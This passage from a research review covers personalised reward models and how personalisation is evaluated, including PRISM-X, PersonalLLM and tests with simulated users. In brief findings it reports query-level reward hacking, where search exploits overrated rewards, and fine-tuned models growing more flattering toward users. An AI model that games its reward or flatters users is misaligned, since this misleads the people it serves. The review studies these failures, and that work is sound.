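The low scores for HPSv3 and Q-Align are consistent with the experiment in which people gave fewer top grades to images tuned on HPS v2.1. Maerten and colleagues found that both scorers pushed the images toward an oversaturated "AI look". The predictor learned from ratings of recent images, and people may have marked that look down in those ratings. This could be one reason why images tuned to another participant still beat the untuned ones.

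### Steering a frozen generator with past choices

*Personalize at Test Time* comes much closer to the basic formula. It starts with about 512 visual attributes, covering things like colour palette, composition and mood. A vision-language model marks which attributes appear in each of 50,000 images, and a second network compresses the marks into 50 dimensions. A third network learns to score any image on those dimensions. A user's reward for an image is a weighted sum of its 50 scores.

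Each user's weights have two parts:

w_u = G + b_u

G is the same for everyone and represents average taste, while b_u represents how the user differs from it. Training penalises large values of b_u, so the estimate for someone who has made few choices stays close to the average and moves away only as they make more. Training also alternates between fitting the weights and improving the network that scores the dimensions.

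On the choices held back from 631 Pick-a-Pic users, the full method predicted 77.1% correctly, compared with 69.5% when it used the same weights for everyone. This comparison isolates personalisation better than the one between PAMELA and HPSv3, because both versions use the same architecture and data. The gain from personal weights was between 5.5% and 7.9% whether users had supplied a dozen choices or more than 60.

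The 77.1% is not comparable with PAMELA's 66.3%. All 631 users contributed to training, and the images came from older generators, which probably differed more in quality. People also tend to try several versions of one idea when they use an image generator, so some test pairs may closely resemble training pairs unless the split keeps those versions together.

The method makes a personalised image by keeping Stable Diffusion 3.5 frozen and adjusting the starting noise over 30 steps to raise the user's reward, as ReNO does with a general reward model. Adding a new user therefore requires only a new list of weights, and the same reward could guide a different generator.

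GPT-5.5 judged the results. It used ten pairs of images with the user's recorded choices to write a profile of the user's taste, then chose which of two new images fitted the profile better. It chose the personalised image over the ordinary one in 63.0% of comparisons, compared with 58.5% for fine-tuning the generator to respond to a profile of the user and 55.7% for adding a written profile to the prompt. Scores from PickScore, HPS, CLIP and the aesthetic predictor barely changed, so the gain doesn't come from images that are better in general.

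None of the 631 users saw the images, so the 63.0% depends on how well GPT-5.5 can infer a user's taste from ten choices. The older language models in Barreto and colleagues' test couldn't do this at all, though GPT-5.5 is much more capable and the task was different. Researchers could check GPT-5.5 by having it predict some of the users' held-back choices. They could also add the control from PAMELA, in which GPT-5.5 would compare each user's images with those made for someone else.

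### Why more samples may not help

Another way to personalise without retraining the generator is to produce several candidates and keep the one with the highest personal score. *Test-Time Personalization* (Zhang and He, 2026) found that generating more candidates often doesn't help, even though the best of 30 is usually better than the best of 5, and explained why.

They tested language models on five writing tasks, including headlines, abstracts and product reviews. For N candidates, the expected quality of the selected one is roughly:

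quality(N) ≈ μ + ρ · σ · c · √(ln N)

Here μ is the average quality of the candidates for that user, σ is how much their quality varies, and c is a constant. The important term is ρ, the correlation between the reward model's scores and the user's true preferences. When selection is perfect (ρ = 1), going from 5 candidates to 30 raises the gain over a random pick by 45%. Extra candidates don't help when ρ = 0, and they make the result worse when ρ is negative.

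An average correlation can hide two kinds of failure. Zhang and He trained a separate reward model for each user and found that, for some users, the model gave every candidate output nearly the same score. They call this user-level collapse. On product reviews, it happened to 25% of users. It was most common among users whose candidates were all about equally good, since the model then had little to learn from. On another task, writing titles for academic papers, a general reward model's scores were negatively correlated with true quality for 46% of queries, and the per-user models' scores were for 37%. They call this query-level reward hacking.

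They combine the two failures in one formula for the effective correlation:

ρ_eff = (1 − α) · [(1 − β)ρ₊ − β|ρ₋|]

α is the share of users whose scores have collapsed, and β is the share of queries with a negative correlation. The average correlations on the good and bad queries are ρ₊ and ρ₋. Suppose α = 0.2, β = 0.4, ρ₊ = 0.5 and ρ₋ = −0.4. Then ρ_eff is 0.8 × (0.30 − 0.16), or about 0.11, so extra candidates bring only about a ninth of the gain that perfect selection would.

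Their remedy trains the per-user reward model to predict both a score and its uncertainty about that score. The training loss gives less weight to examples where the uncertainty is high, so the model can treat confusing examples as noise instead of distorting its scores to fit them. Across the five tasks, collapse fell from 15% of users to none, negative correlations fell from 25% of queries to 6%, and the effective correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.61. With 30 candidates, the new model achieved between 51% and 84% of the gain available from perfect selection, depending on the task.

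These experiments define "true preference" as the overlap between a candidate's words and the words of the text the user wrote. This measures how closely the candidate imitates the user's writing, which may differ from what the user likes to read. The experiments also used only the 20 or 30 users with the longest histories in each dataset, so the remedy may not work for a new user with ten choices. Zhang and He exclude that case from their claims.

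The diagnosis probably applies to any method that searches for high personal scores, including adjusting the starting noise, because the search favors images that the reward model overrates. If a user's weights fit their taste badly, searching harder will take the images further from what they want.

### A benchmark for personal criteria

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a reward model can tell which of two good answers suits a particular person. It starts from a dataset that pairs each question with the user's earlier questions and a list of what that user wants the answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash writes one answer that addresses the list and another that avoids it. The benchmark has 2,830 such pairs of answers on arts, lifestyle and society, each for a different user.

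Five annotators checked the answers on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows the range of average ratings over the three subjects.

| Quality | Answer that follows the criteria | Answer that avoids them |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 4.94–4.99 | 4.55–4.72 |
| Relevance | 4.97–4.99 | 4.50–4.63 |
| Helpfulness | 4.89–4.97 | 4.30–4.55 |
| Fit with the user's criteria | 4.84–4.93 | 1.44–1.49 |

The personal criteria make the largest difference. But the answers that avoid them are also somewhat worse on every general quality, so the pairs don't completely isolate personal preference.

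The best reward model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 75.9% on lifestyle questions and 72.4% and 75.5% on the other two subjects, all without any information about the user. Ma and colleagues explain that personal criteria partly overlap with general good sense. For example, someone with a problem at work may want advice on talking to their supervisor, and most people would consider an answer without it incomplete. The 75.9% therefore measures how well a model can score on this benchmark using general taste alone, and provides little evidence about personalisation.

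When Gemini received the user's actual criteria, its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%. The hard part is working out those criteria from the user's history. Adding the earlier questions to the prompt made ordinary reward models less accurate. Ma and colleagues did better by training a separate model to predict the criteria from the history, then giving those predictions to the reward model.

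PAL scored between 48.8% and 51.5%, no better than chance, but this wasn't a fair test. The benchmark has one question per user, so there are no earlier choices from which to fit a user's weights. Ma and colleagues replaced that step with a network that predicts the weights from a written profile, which reflects what the user has asked rather than what they chose. They also trained this modified version on data from a different source.

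A benchmark of this kind is useful only if a reward model that scores well on it also leads to better outputs. Ma and colleagues tested this with six reward models. They used each one to select the best of 16 answers from a small language model and to tune that model by reinforcement learning. A larger language model graded the results against the users' criteria. This grader agreed with the annotators 97.5% of the time about which answer in a benchmark pair was better.

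The rank correlation between benchmark scores and final results was 0.26 for selection and 0.37 for tuning. Two earlier personalised benchmarks had correlations between 0.03 and 0.14. With only six reward models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the evidence is too weak to support Ma and colleagues' conclusion that their benchmark is a faithful predictor. The benchmark did pick out the best reward model for both uses, but the model it ranked last, the smallest version of InternLM2, came second in both.

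### What personalisation can cost

A reward model that adapts to one person may get worse at things that everyone needs. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, call this the personalisation tax. They compared eight methods on three sets of text preferences and found that the gains and losses from personalisation both depend on how much the users disagree.

One of the datasets contains the choices of five real annotators who compared summaries. Each agreed with the majority 81% to 87% of the time, so personalisation could add little, and nearly all the methods performed about equally well. The other two datasets use simulated users with strongly conflicting preferences, and the gap between the best and worst methods there reached 36%. A separate reward model for each user was a strong baseline, and a method that also learned from other users improved on it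 by up to 6%.

In one simulated set, one of the eight users agreed with the majority on only 33% of pairs. A general reward model predicted this user's preferences poorly, but a separate model for the user predicted them well. The method with the best average only partly captured them, because learning from other users helps less when their preferences differ. PAL and the PAMELA predictor, which build a new person's taste from known ones, could have the same weakness.

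Dong and colleagues also tested new users who had supplied between 30 and 300 choices. Borrowing the reward model of the most similar known user was only slightly better than using a general one. A network trained to infer preferences from a few examples did much better, and came close to a model trained on a user's full data. But simulated users, unlike real people, never contradict themselves. Dong and colleagues think that human consistency is unlikely to exceed 0.9 on a standard measure of reliability, which limits how accurate any personalised model can be.

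To measure the tax, they took a reward model that was good at judging safety and reasoning, fine-tuned it on individual users' preferences, and retested it on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for general reward models. Fine-tuning on the real annotators' data hardly changed the scores. Fine-tuning on the two simulated sets made the models better at predicting their users' preferences but lowered their safety and reasoning scores by up to 20%.

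These losses are in the reward model's judgement, and Dong and colleagues didn't use that model to tune a generator, but the danger is still fairly clear. None of the users had asked for less safe answers or worse reasoning, but fine-tuning on their tastes in style and detail seems to have overwritten abilities that the preference data didn't cover.

Methods that freeze the features and fit only a few weights might degrade the model less, since they don't change the underlying network. But a user's weights could still favour a confident, concise answer over a correct one. Barreto and colleagues point out that developers can add hand-made features for qualities such as safety and factual accuracy. If developers gave those features the same weights for everyone, each user's choices would adjust only the other weights. The fixed weights would have to be large enough to withstand strong personal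 preferences, and someone would have to decide which qualities no user may trade away.

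## Real people, simulated users and the answers they choose from

Someone's choice between two outputs can only reveal a preference about something on which the outputs differ. In the weighted-sum formula for a personalised reward model, the predicted choice of user u between A and B depends on

w_u · (φ(A) − φ(B))

If answers A and B score the same on a feature, the user's weight on that feature is multiplied by zero. If this happens in every pair in a dataset, the votes contain no information about the weight, however many people vote.

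*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. Developers usually have language models write the candidate replies. If those models nearly always write secular replies, religious users will usually have only those to choose from, and their preference for a religious reply will rarely enter the data.

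### How narrow the candidates are

Zhang and colleagues compared people's choices with language models' answers to the same everyday prompts. The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 adults in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of the 60 prompts and chose one of four replies to each.

Most of the prompts tested one of two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress autonomy and tolerance. Each prompt had four replies: one at each end of a dimension, one balanced reply, and one ordinary answer from the language model Llama 3.3 70B.

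People's scores varied widely within every country, and the countries resembled one another. The 21 language models varied little. In English, nearly all of them gave secular, self-expressive answers, and only 41% of people matched or exceeded the lowest model score on both dimensions.

The 41% figure is less reliable than it looks because it leaves out every case in which someone chose the ordinary Llama answer, which Americans did 61% of the time and Indians 35%. An American's scores on the two dimensions together rest on only five or six choices on average, and with so few, people who chose at random would also differ a lot from one another. A second measurement avoids this problem because it uses only the candidate replies. When a model wrote four replies independently, at least one was traditional for 15% of prompts and at least one was a survival reply for 30%, averaged over the models.

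The remedy is to have one model write all four replies together and tell it that they should "represent diverse values". Zhang and colleagues call this negatively correlated sampling, because once the set contains one kind of reply, another of the same kind becomes less likely. It raised coverage to 60% for traditional replies and 53% for survival replies, although the instruction named neither kind.

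They then tested whether better candidates make varied preferences easier to learn. The prompts came from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated the answers of 21 language models. GPT-4o picked the reply in each set that best expressed a given value, and they tuned two Llama models on those picks. The table shows how often the 8-billion-parameter model expressed the value more strongly after DPO than before, with GPT-4o again as the judge.

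| Value to learn | Candidates from one model, written independently | Candidates from 21 models, written independently | Candidates from one model, written together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

Using 21 models instead of one helped with two of the values, but much less than writing the replies together did. Negatively correlated candidates gave the best result in 31 of 32 cases, which covered four tuning methods, two model sizes and four values.

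No people took part in this experiment, and the same model chose the replies and graded the results. These limits hardly weaken the negative finding, because even a voter with one fixed preference could barely teach that preference by choosing among the usual candidates. The positive finding is narrower, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, because it covers only two dimensions of values. It doesn't show that the method would bring out other differences, such as in humour or in how much detail people want.

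They used the method to collect a new dataset, Community Alignment, from paid annotators in the same five countries.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Median comparisons per person | 19 | 67 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Prompts judged by at least 10 people | None | 2,582 |

The last row matters most because it lets researchers measure disagreement directly. However, the instructions for generating shared prompts ruled out politics and health, so those prompts may miss some of the sharpest conflicts. The annotators also needed some English, and 77% of the Americans had finished a degree after secondary school.

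Varied candidates don't guarantee that a reward model will serve unusual tastes. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) studied models that predict how individual annotators will label a text. The models were more accurate for annotators who agreed more with the others, and having more labels from a person made no significant difference. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that collecting more data from people with unpopular opinions may not be enough.

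### Users made from reward models

Most research on personalisation does not involve real users. Balepur, Hamada and colleagues reviewed 31 papers on the subject from a leading 2025 conference on language processing in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026). Eighteen used synthetic user data, 17 used language models as judges, and only two included studies with real end users.

PersonalLLM (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2024) is an influential benchmark that simulates users with ten public reward models. It has 10,402 open-ended prompts, each with eight answers from strong language models. Each simulated user's score for an answer is a weighted sum of the ten reward models' scores.

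The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random sets of positive numbers that add up to one. To simulate a user, one can take a random number for each reward model from a gamma distribution with shape α, then divide each number by the total. A small α usually makes one weight much larger than the rest, and a large α makes the weights nearly equal.

The average sum of the squared weights shows how mixed the users are. It is 1 for a user who copies a single reward model and 0.1 for an equal blend of all ten. For ten reward models, the average is (1 + α)/(1 + 10α):

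| α | Average sum of squared weights |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.92 |
| 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.18 |

Zollo and colleagues use α = 0.05 for their main experiments, so one or two reward models dominate most of their users.

They offer several kinds of evidence that these users are diverse. Among 1,000 users, the most popular of the eight answers won a majority for only about half of the prompts. When they instead prompted one reward model to judge on behalf of 500 described people, the most popular answer won a majority for nearly 90% of prompts. For about 60% of prompts, at least five answers were each at least one user's favourite, compared with 30% for the described people. Users also disagreed more on prompts containing words like "imagine" or "poem" than on those beginning with "who" or "when".

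The comparison favors PersonalLLM because it compares a mixture of ten reward models to one reward model given different descriptions in its prompt. The RMGAP benchmark found that reward models often respond weakly to such descriptions.

Another test compared the simulated users' answers to opinion-poll questions with those of the American public. The simulated users scored 0.839 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and they matched 59 of 60 demographic groups better than any language model in an earlier study. But ada, a small early OpenAI model, scored between 0.79 and 0.83 on the groups Zollo and colleagues list, while the far more capable text-davinci-003 scored about 0.70. So a population may be able to score well just by spreading its answers widely, even if its opinions don't resemble those of real people.

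### What success with these users shows

Every simulated user in PersonalLLM is a weighted combination of the same ten reward models. If all ten score answer A above answer B, every simulated user prefers A, because no weight is negative. No simulated user then represents the real people who prefer B, however many users the researchers draw.

The benchmark also makes the learning problem easier than it is with people. A method only has to estimate nine independent numbers for each user. The users are also perfectly consistent and, as in Barreto and colleagues' first test, fit the assumption behind reward features exactly. Success on the benchmark therefore shows that a method can infer from limited feedback where a user lies among known tastes, but not that real people's tastes lie among them.

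Some of the success may not come from personalisation. Zollo and colleagues put examples of a user's preferred answers into the prompt of a small language model, and its new answers scored higher for that user. The score also rose when the examples were the answers the user liked least, falsely labelled as favourites. The examples came from stronger models, so the small model could improve by imitating them, whatever the user wanted. Correctly labelled favourites raised the score most, and their extra gain over the mislabelled examples is the better measure of personalisation.

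Zollo and colleagues don't claim that their simulated users depict people accurately. They compare PersonalLLM with ImageNet, a set of labelled pictures. Few people need software to distinguish 120 breeds of dog, but the progress researchers made on ImageNet carried over to practical uses. The analogy is a fair defence of artificial tasks, but progress on PersonalLLM may not carry over in the same way, because its preferences are themselves artificial, while ImageNet contained photographs of real dogs.

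### PRISM-X: people judge the models made for them

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, ran the test that simulated benchmarks stand in for. They tuned language models on the PRISM ratings from 2023, then invited the raters back in 2025 to judge the results. The 530 people who returned lived in 52 countries. Each compared four models without knowing which was which:

- The base model was Llama 3.1 8B, with only its developer's general preference tuning.
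- The pooled model was the same model after DPO on everyone's PRISM preferences.
- The personalised model also used DPO, but learned a representation of each user.
- The prompted model received a description of the user in its prompt. Some participants got a version with 8 billion parameters and others one with 70 billion. The description gave either demographics alone or demographics with a summary of the person's preferences by GPT-4o.

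The personalised model represents each user as a weighted mix of shared components, much as PAL mixes typical tastes. It turns this mix into ten artificial tokens that go before the prompt. Training combines two DPO losses, one computed with the user's own tokens and one with generic tokens that serve for anyone unknown:

loss = α · (loss with the user's tokens) + (1 − α) · (loss with generic tokens)

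Here α sets the balance between them and has nothing to do with the α in PersonalLLM.

Participants held conversations on four subjects: anything they liked, their values, something controversial, and their emotional wellbeing. Emotional wellbeing was not in the original data. Participants chose the best of four replies to their opening message, talked with all four models for at least two minutes, then ranked and rated the models. They also stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription, though they didn't actually pay anything.

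| Model | Chosen after the first reply | Rating out of 100, against base | Weekly price, against base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Base | 22.0% | – | – |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Most of the gain came from training on a varied group of people, and about a quarter came from adapting to the individual. The personalised model scored 1.5 points higher than the pooled model in the ratings, a statistically significant difference, but the final rankings showed no significant difference. Based on the first choices, people would pick the personalised model over the pooled one about 53% of the time. In the PAMELA study, images tuned to the viewer beat images tuned to somebody else by a similar margin.

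The pooled model may already have been partly personalised. People tend to ask about the same things they did two years earlier, and a model can learn which answers suit the kind of person who asks a given question. Kirk and colleagues suggest this as one reason for the small gap. It would also explain why training on people with conflicting wishes did not make the pooled model worse for them on average.

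Reply length explains part of the results. Each extra 100 characters in a first reply multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57. The fine-tuned models averaged 355 characters, the base model 306 and the prompted models 262. After adjusting for length, the personalised model still beat the base model on all three main measures, but the pooled model's lead shrank more than the personalised model's. The prompted models' disadvantage in the rankings was no longer significant. The results are weak evidence against prompting in general, because the prompts were simple and the models small.

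Fine-tuning also made the models more flattering and more inclined to act like a friend, according to GPT-5.4's grades. Participants gave higher ratings to replies with both traits, and this held after adjusting for length. The ratings and rankings can't show whether people are better off after months of using such a model.

All 530 participants had supplied training data, so the study doesn't test personalisation for new people. It also lacks PAMELA's control, in which people judge outputs made for somebody else. Without that control, some of the small gap between the personalised and pooled models could come from differences in training rather than from tailoring to the user.

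### Copies of the participants

Kirk and colleagues then repeated the experiment, using GPT-4o to simulate each participant from their demographics and their own descriptions of their values and of how they wanted AI to behave. One kind of simulated participant ranked the models after reading the four conversations the real person had held, and the other kind did so after holding its own conversations.

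Both kinds of simulated users estimated each model's overall popularity well, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.98 with the human estimates. With only four models, though, a high correlation mostly requires getting the large gaps right. The simulated users that read the human conversations ranked the pooled model above the personalised one, so they were wrong about individual personalisation.

The simulated users were much worse at predicting the person they were copying. The table compares their rankings with the person's own using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 on average for random ones and −1 for reversed ones. The first row instead compares each person's ranking with the ratings they gave in the same session.

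| Judge | Same favourite | Kendall's τ | Ranked the first-listed model best | Ranked the last-listed model best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's own ratings | 68.8% | 0.57 | 24.1% | 28.6% |
| Copy that read the person's conversations | 40.1% | 0.22 | 33.8% | 15.0% |
| Copy that held its own conversations | 32.3% | 0.11 | 44.9% | 7.2% |
| Random choice | 25% | 0 | 25% | 25% |

Someone who knew nothing about the participant would do about as well as the copy's 32.3% by always naming the personalised model. The odds that Kirk and colleagues report imply that people ranked that model first about a third of the time.

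The order in which the models were listed affected the copies more than it affected people. The copies that held their own conversations ranked the first-listed model best six times as often as the last-listed one. The order was random, so this bias averages out over a large group. That helps explain how the copies could get the overall ranking right while misjudging individuals.

The simulated copies shared some biases with real people, favouring longer, more specific and more flattering replies to a similar degree. The copies can therefore help detect when a model wins by writing more, but they can't independently check whether longer replies should win.

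In conversation, the simulated copies often chose familiar policy debates such as universal basic income, while only real people brought up abortion, immigration to Britain or recent news. The copies resembled one another far more than people did, especially when discussing their emotional wellbeing. They also flattered the models more, averaging 3.4 on a ten-point scale against 1.2 for people.

These differences changed how the models behaved. The model tended to flatter more in its next reply when a person became more flattering, but less when a simulated copy did. A developer who tested only with copies could miss the escalation seen with people.

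GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Kirk and colleagues describe their approach as widely used but fairly naive. Newer models and simulators trained on real conversations may do better. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared how often AI agents completed tasks with simulated users and with Americans. Tests with simulated users underestimated the agents' success on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones, so a simple correction wouldn't fix the problem.

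### Where model judges fail on real users

Language models can also misjudge real users when the task isn't to simulate them. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) studied three steps of personalisation: working out facts about a user from past conversations, deciding which facts matter for a new prompt, and writing the reply.

Each step worked less well with data from real people. Annotators found problems with an extra 22% of the facts extracted from real conversations, compared with synthetic ones. A typical error was to conclude that someone was learning French because they had once asked for a translation. People marked about 20% of facts as relevant, while language models marked 40% to 60%. The models agreed with one another more than the annotators agreed among themselves, but much less with the annotators, so a panel of models would have seemed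 reliable despite judging relevance differently from people.

In the last step, five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote replies using only the facts that people considered relevant. Annotators judged 54.6% of the personalised replies to be no better than generic ones, while model judges rated them higher. Several of these judges favoured replies that openly mentioned a fact about the user, as in "Given your interest in machine learning", but these mentions made almost no difference to the annotators.

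The best model judge's ratings had a correlation of only about 0.37 with the human ratings. But the three annotators' ratings correlated with one another at 0.325, so much of the shortfall may come from disagreement among people. The annotators were also judging on behalf of strangers, and the users whose conversations supplied the facts might have liked the personalised replies more or found them more intrusive.

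Balepur and colleagues built a research assistant that infers a profile from papers a researcher selects, suggests ways to tailor its answer and writes a report from the scientific literature. In tests with synthetic users and model judges, it did well on most of 16 measures. They then had 21 computer scientists who already used such tools try it in 90-minute interviews.

The participants were satisfied with 73% of its profiles, suggestions and reports. Their complaints about the rest revealed nine common kinds of error that the earlier measures had not detected. For example, some profiles applied a claim from one paper to all of a person's work, and some suggestions narrowed a question too much.

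Balepur and colleagues tested whether model judges could have caught these errors by having four judges predict which outputs the participants would like. The judges received the same context as the participants, a definition of each kind of error and six examples. The test contained two liked outputs for every disliked one, so always predicting "liked" would be right two thirds of the time. No judge did significantly better than this baseline.

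The test was deliberately hard, since one of the two liked outputs closely resembled the disliked one in style. A judge's judgments could also contain some information about satisfaction without beating the baseline. Still, a developer who relied on these judges would have done no better than by assuming that users liked everything.

### What simulated users are good for

Collecting judgments from people is too slow and expensive for some purposes. The 530 participants in PRISM-X earned £12 an hour and took 52 minutes on average, so their pay came to about £5,500, which is affordable for one comparison of four models. But a developer may want to compare hundreds of versions, and tuning by reinforcement learning can require hundreds of thousands of scores. For this reason, *Same Verdict, Different Readers* (2026) uses simulated readers to train a system that rewrites fact-checking explanations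 for different audiences.

Simulations are also repeatable. A researcher can test two methods on exactly the same users and change one thing at a time, such as the number of choices each user supplies or how strongly users disagree. With PersonalLLM, the researcher also knows each user's true weights, which is impossible in a study of real people, and can check whether a method recovers them.

These strengths make simulation useful for finding bugs, studying how a method behaves under known conditions and discarding methods that fail even when their assumptions hold. The PRISM-X results also support using it to rank models that differ a lot in overall popularity, provided the order of presentation is random. Studies of personalisation often need to choose between two nearly tied methods and to predict which output a particular person would prefer, and the results don't support using simulation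 for either.

Simulated users are least suitable as evidence about people who haven't been asked for their preferences. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) reports the criticism that replacing participants with simulations creates an illusion of human involvement while silencing the people affected. The risk is greatest for groups with unusual preferences, because a simulator that assigns them typical ones will make a general model appear to serve them well.

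Checking a simulator against people on the same task can give researchers more reason to trust it. Kirk and colleagues released their simulated conversations and judgements alongside the human ones, so anyone with a better simulator can test whether it predicts what these 530 people chose.

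## What evidence would show broad alignment

Suppose a researcher draws four preferences at random from everything people want from an image generator, and a tuning method works on all four. The method could still fail on about half of the rest. If it fails on a share f of all preferences, the chance of four successes is (1 − f)⁴, which is about 5% when f is 53%. Four successes therefore rule out only failure shares above about 53% at the 95% confidence level.

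After n successes and no failures, the upper bound on the failure share is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Preferences tested, all successes | Failure share could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends that surgeons who have had no complications in n operations estimate the upper bound on their complication rate as about 3/n when n is above 30. Smaller samples need the exact formula. The usual formula for error bars, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), gives a margin of zero when every trial succeeds. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns against using it on small benchmarks. In a test of 60 preferences, a single failure raises the upper bound on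 the failure rate from 4.9% to 7.7%.

All of these figures assume random draws, but researchers choose general reward models such as PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward for convenience. If four reward models are so similar that a method works on all of them or on none, they amount to one trial, and the bound rises to 95%. A worse problem is that a preference cannot be drawn if no public reward model measures it. Even 300 successes on general reward models would put no bound on the failure rate among people who want grainy or gloomy pictures.

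### Covering views, following a request and matching frequencies

Before testing a generator, researchers have to decide what it should do when people disagree. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, survey work available by mid-October 2026 and distinguish three goals. In their example, a model asked whether a city should expand its car-free streets could present the range of views people hold, argue from a perspective the user specifies, or give each answer as often as people in some population do.

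Testing for the first goal, Overton pluralism, requires evidence of which views people support. Wu and Bodhwani measure coverage, the share of those views that the model presents, and validity, the share of the model's views that people support. If people support four views and the model presents five, three of which match, coverage is 75% and validity is 60%. A model could raise its coverage by listing every imaginable view, but this would lower its validity.

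For steerable pluralism, following a stated perspective, a change in the output isn't enough. The change has to bring the output closer to what the people concerned say. Wu and Bodhwani suggest comparing two distances:

improvement = distance(default answers, people's answers) − distance(steered answers, people's answers)

Total variation, a common measure of distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of percentages. Suppose 70% of a group prefer option A, and a model chooses A 50% of the time by default and 95% of the time when the prompt names the group. The distance rises from 0.20 to 0.25, so the improvement is −0.05. Naming the group shifted the model's choices in the right direction but too far, so they now match the group's preferences less closely.

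Testing for distributional pluralism, which means matching a population's frequencies, requires comparing whole distributions. Even when the distance between them is small, the model can leave out an answer that some people chose. If 70%, 20% and 10% of people choose three answers and the model gives them 70%, 30% and 0% of the time, the distance is only 0.1, but the model never gives the answer chosen by 10% of people.

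A perfect match can hide even more. In a hypothetical example from Wu and Bodhwani, two groups of equal size have opposite preferences, and the model gets both of them backwards:

| | People choosing A | Model choosing A | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 80% | 20% | 0.6 |
| Second group | 20% | 80% | 0.6 |
| Everyone | 50% | 50% | 0 |

A researcher who checked only the last row would conclude that the model represents the population perfectly.

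The right goal depends on the product. A generator that shows four pictures at a time should try to cover the range of tastes, while one that accepts a written criterion should follow it. Matching how often people hold each preference suits a model that simulates an opinion poll, but when each person gets a single picture, always producing the majority's choice satisfies more people. Wu and Bodhwani treat personalisation separately, because predicting one user's choices well doesn't show that a system represents disagreement in a population.

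They found 29 works that specify both a goal and a real population to compare against. Some works count under more than one heading, making 38 entries in total. Only 4 entries concern covering a range of views, and none of those compares countries or subgroups. Researchers who want to claim that a generator covers the tastes of different groups therefore have few examples to follow.

### Holding out reward models, criteria and people

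A claim of broad alignment covers new reward models, new criteria and new people, so a test should hold out some of each. If researchers change all three at once and the results get worse, they can't tell which change was responsible, so they should also test each change separately. They could change only the reward model, then only the criteria, then only the people, and finally all three together. The prompts should be new every time.

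New criteria should differ in substance from the training criteria. If the training criteria include "visible film grain", testing on "a grainy texture" only shows whether the generator can handle a paraphrase. Researchers can avoid this by grouping similar criteria and holding out whole groups from training. They should also take criteria from requests people have made, because a list they write themselves will tend to contain things they already know how to measure.

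When testing on people, all of a person's votes have to be on the same side of the split. Wu and Bodhwani add that success with one characteristic at a time doesn't guarantee success with combinations. For example, a generator could suit older people on average and women on average, yet suit older women badly.

### Disagreement, agreement and noise

A fixed part of the test should consist of conflict pairs, which are pairs of outputs that different people rank differently. A general reward model can do well on other pairs by predicting average taste. Identifying conflict pairs requires several people to judge the same two outputs.

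The test also needs cases where people agree and the output should stay the same. Everyone who asks for seven birds wants seven, so a personalised generator shouldn't draw six for someone who likes empty space. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a model amplifies stereotypes if it invents differences between groups where people agree. Without these cases, a generator could do well on conflict pairs by exaggerating every difference it has learned.

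*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes a related check for language reward models. The check uses questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right ones. A reward model that strongly prefers "red" to "green" would make a generator less varied for no reason.

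Some apparent disagreement is noise. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports near-zero agreement between readers who compared the same pairs of stories, and therefore analyses each reader separately. Low agreement could mean that the readers have different tastes or that they chose almost at random. Researchers can tell these apart by showing readers some pairs twice, with the order reversed. If people repeat their own choices 80% of the time but agree with one another only 50% of the time, they have different tastes. If they repeat their own choices only 50% of the time, they have no stable preference for a generator to learn.

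A "no preference" option helps for the same reason. *The urban right to AI* (2026) describes a version of the image generator SDXL tuned on criteria that community members defined for public spaces. The evaluation reports how often people preferred the tuned version, preferred the baseline or were neutral, and it counts neutral votes as a result. Many neutral votes may mean the criteria need more discussion.

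### Judging what the tuned generator produces

A reward model can pass all these checks and still be bad to train on. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two language-model judges that explain their reasons before judging. The judges' accuracies differed by at most 0.6 points on three standard benchmarks. Lai and colleagues then used each judge to tune the same 8-billion-parameter model. The training reward rose steadily in both runs, but the tuned model kept improving with one judge and got much worse with the other.

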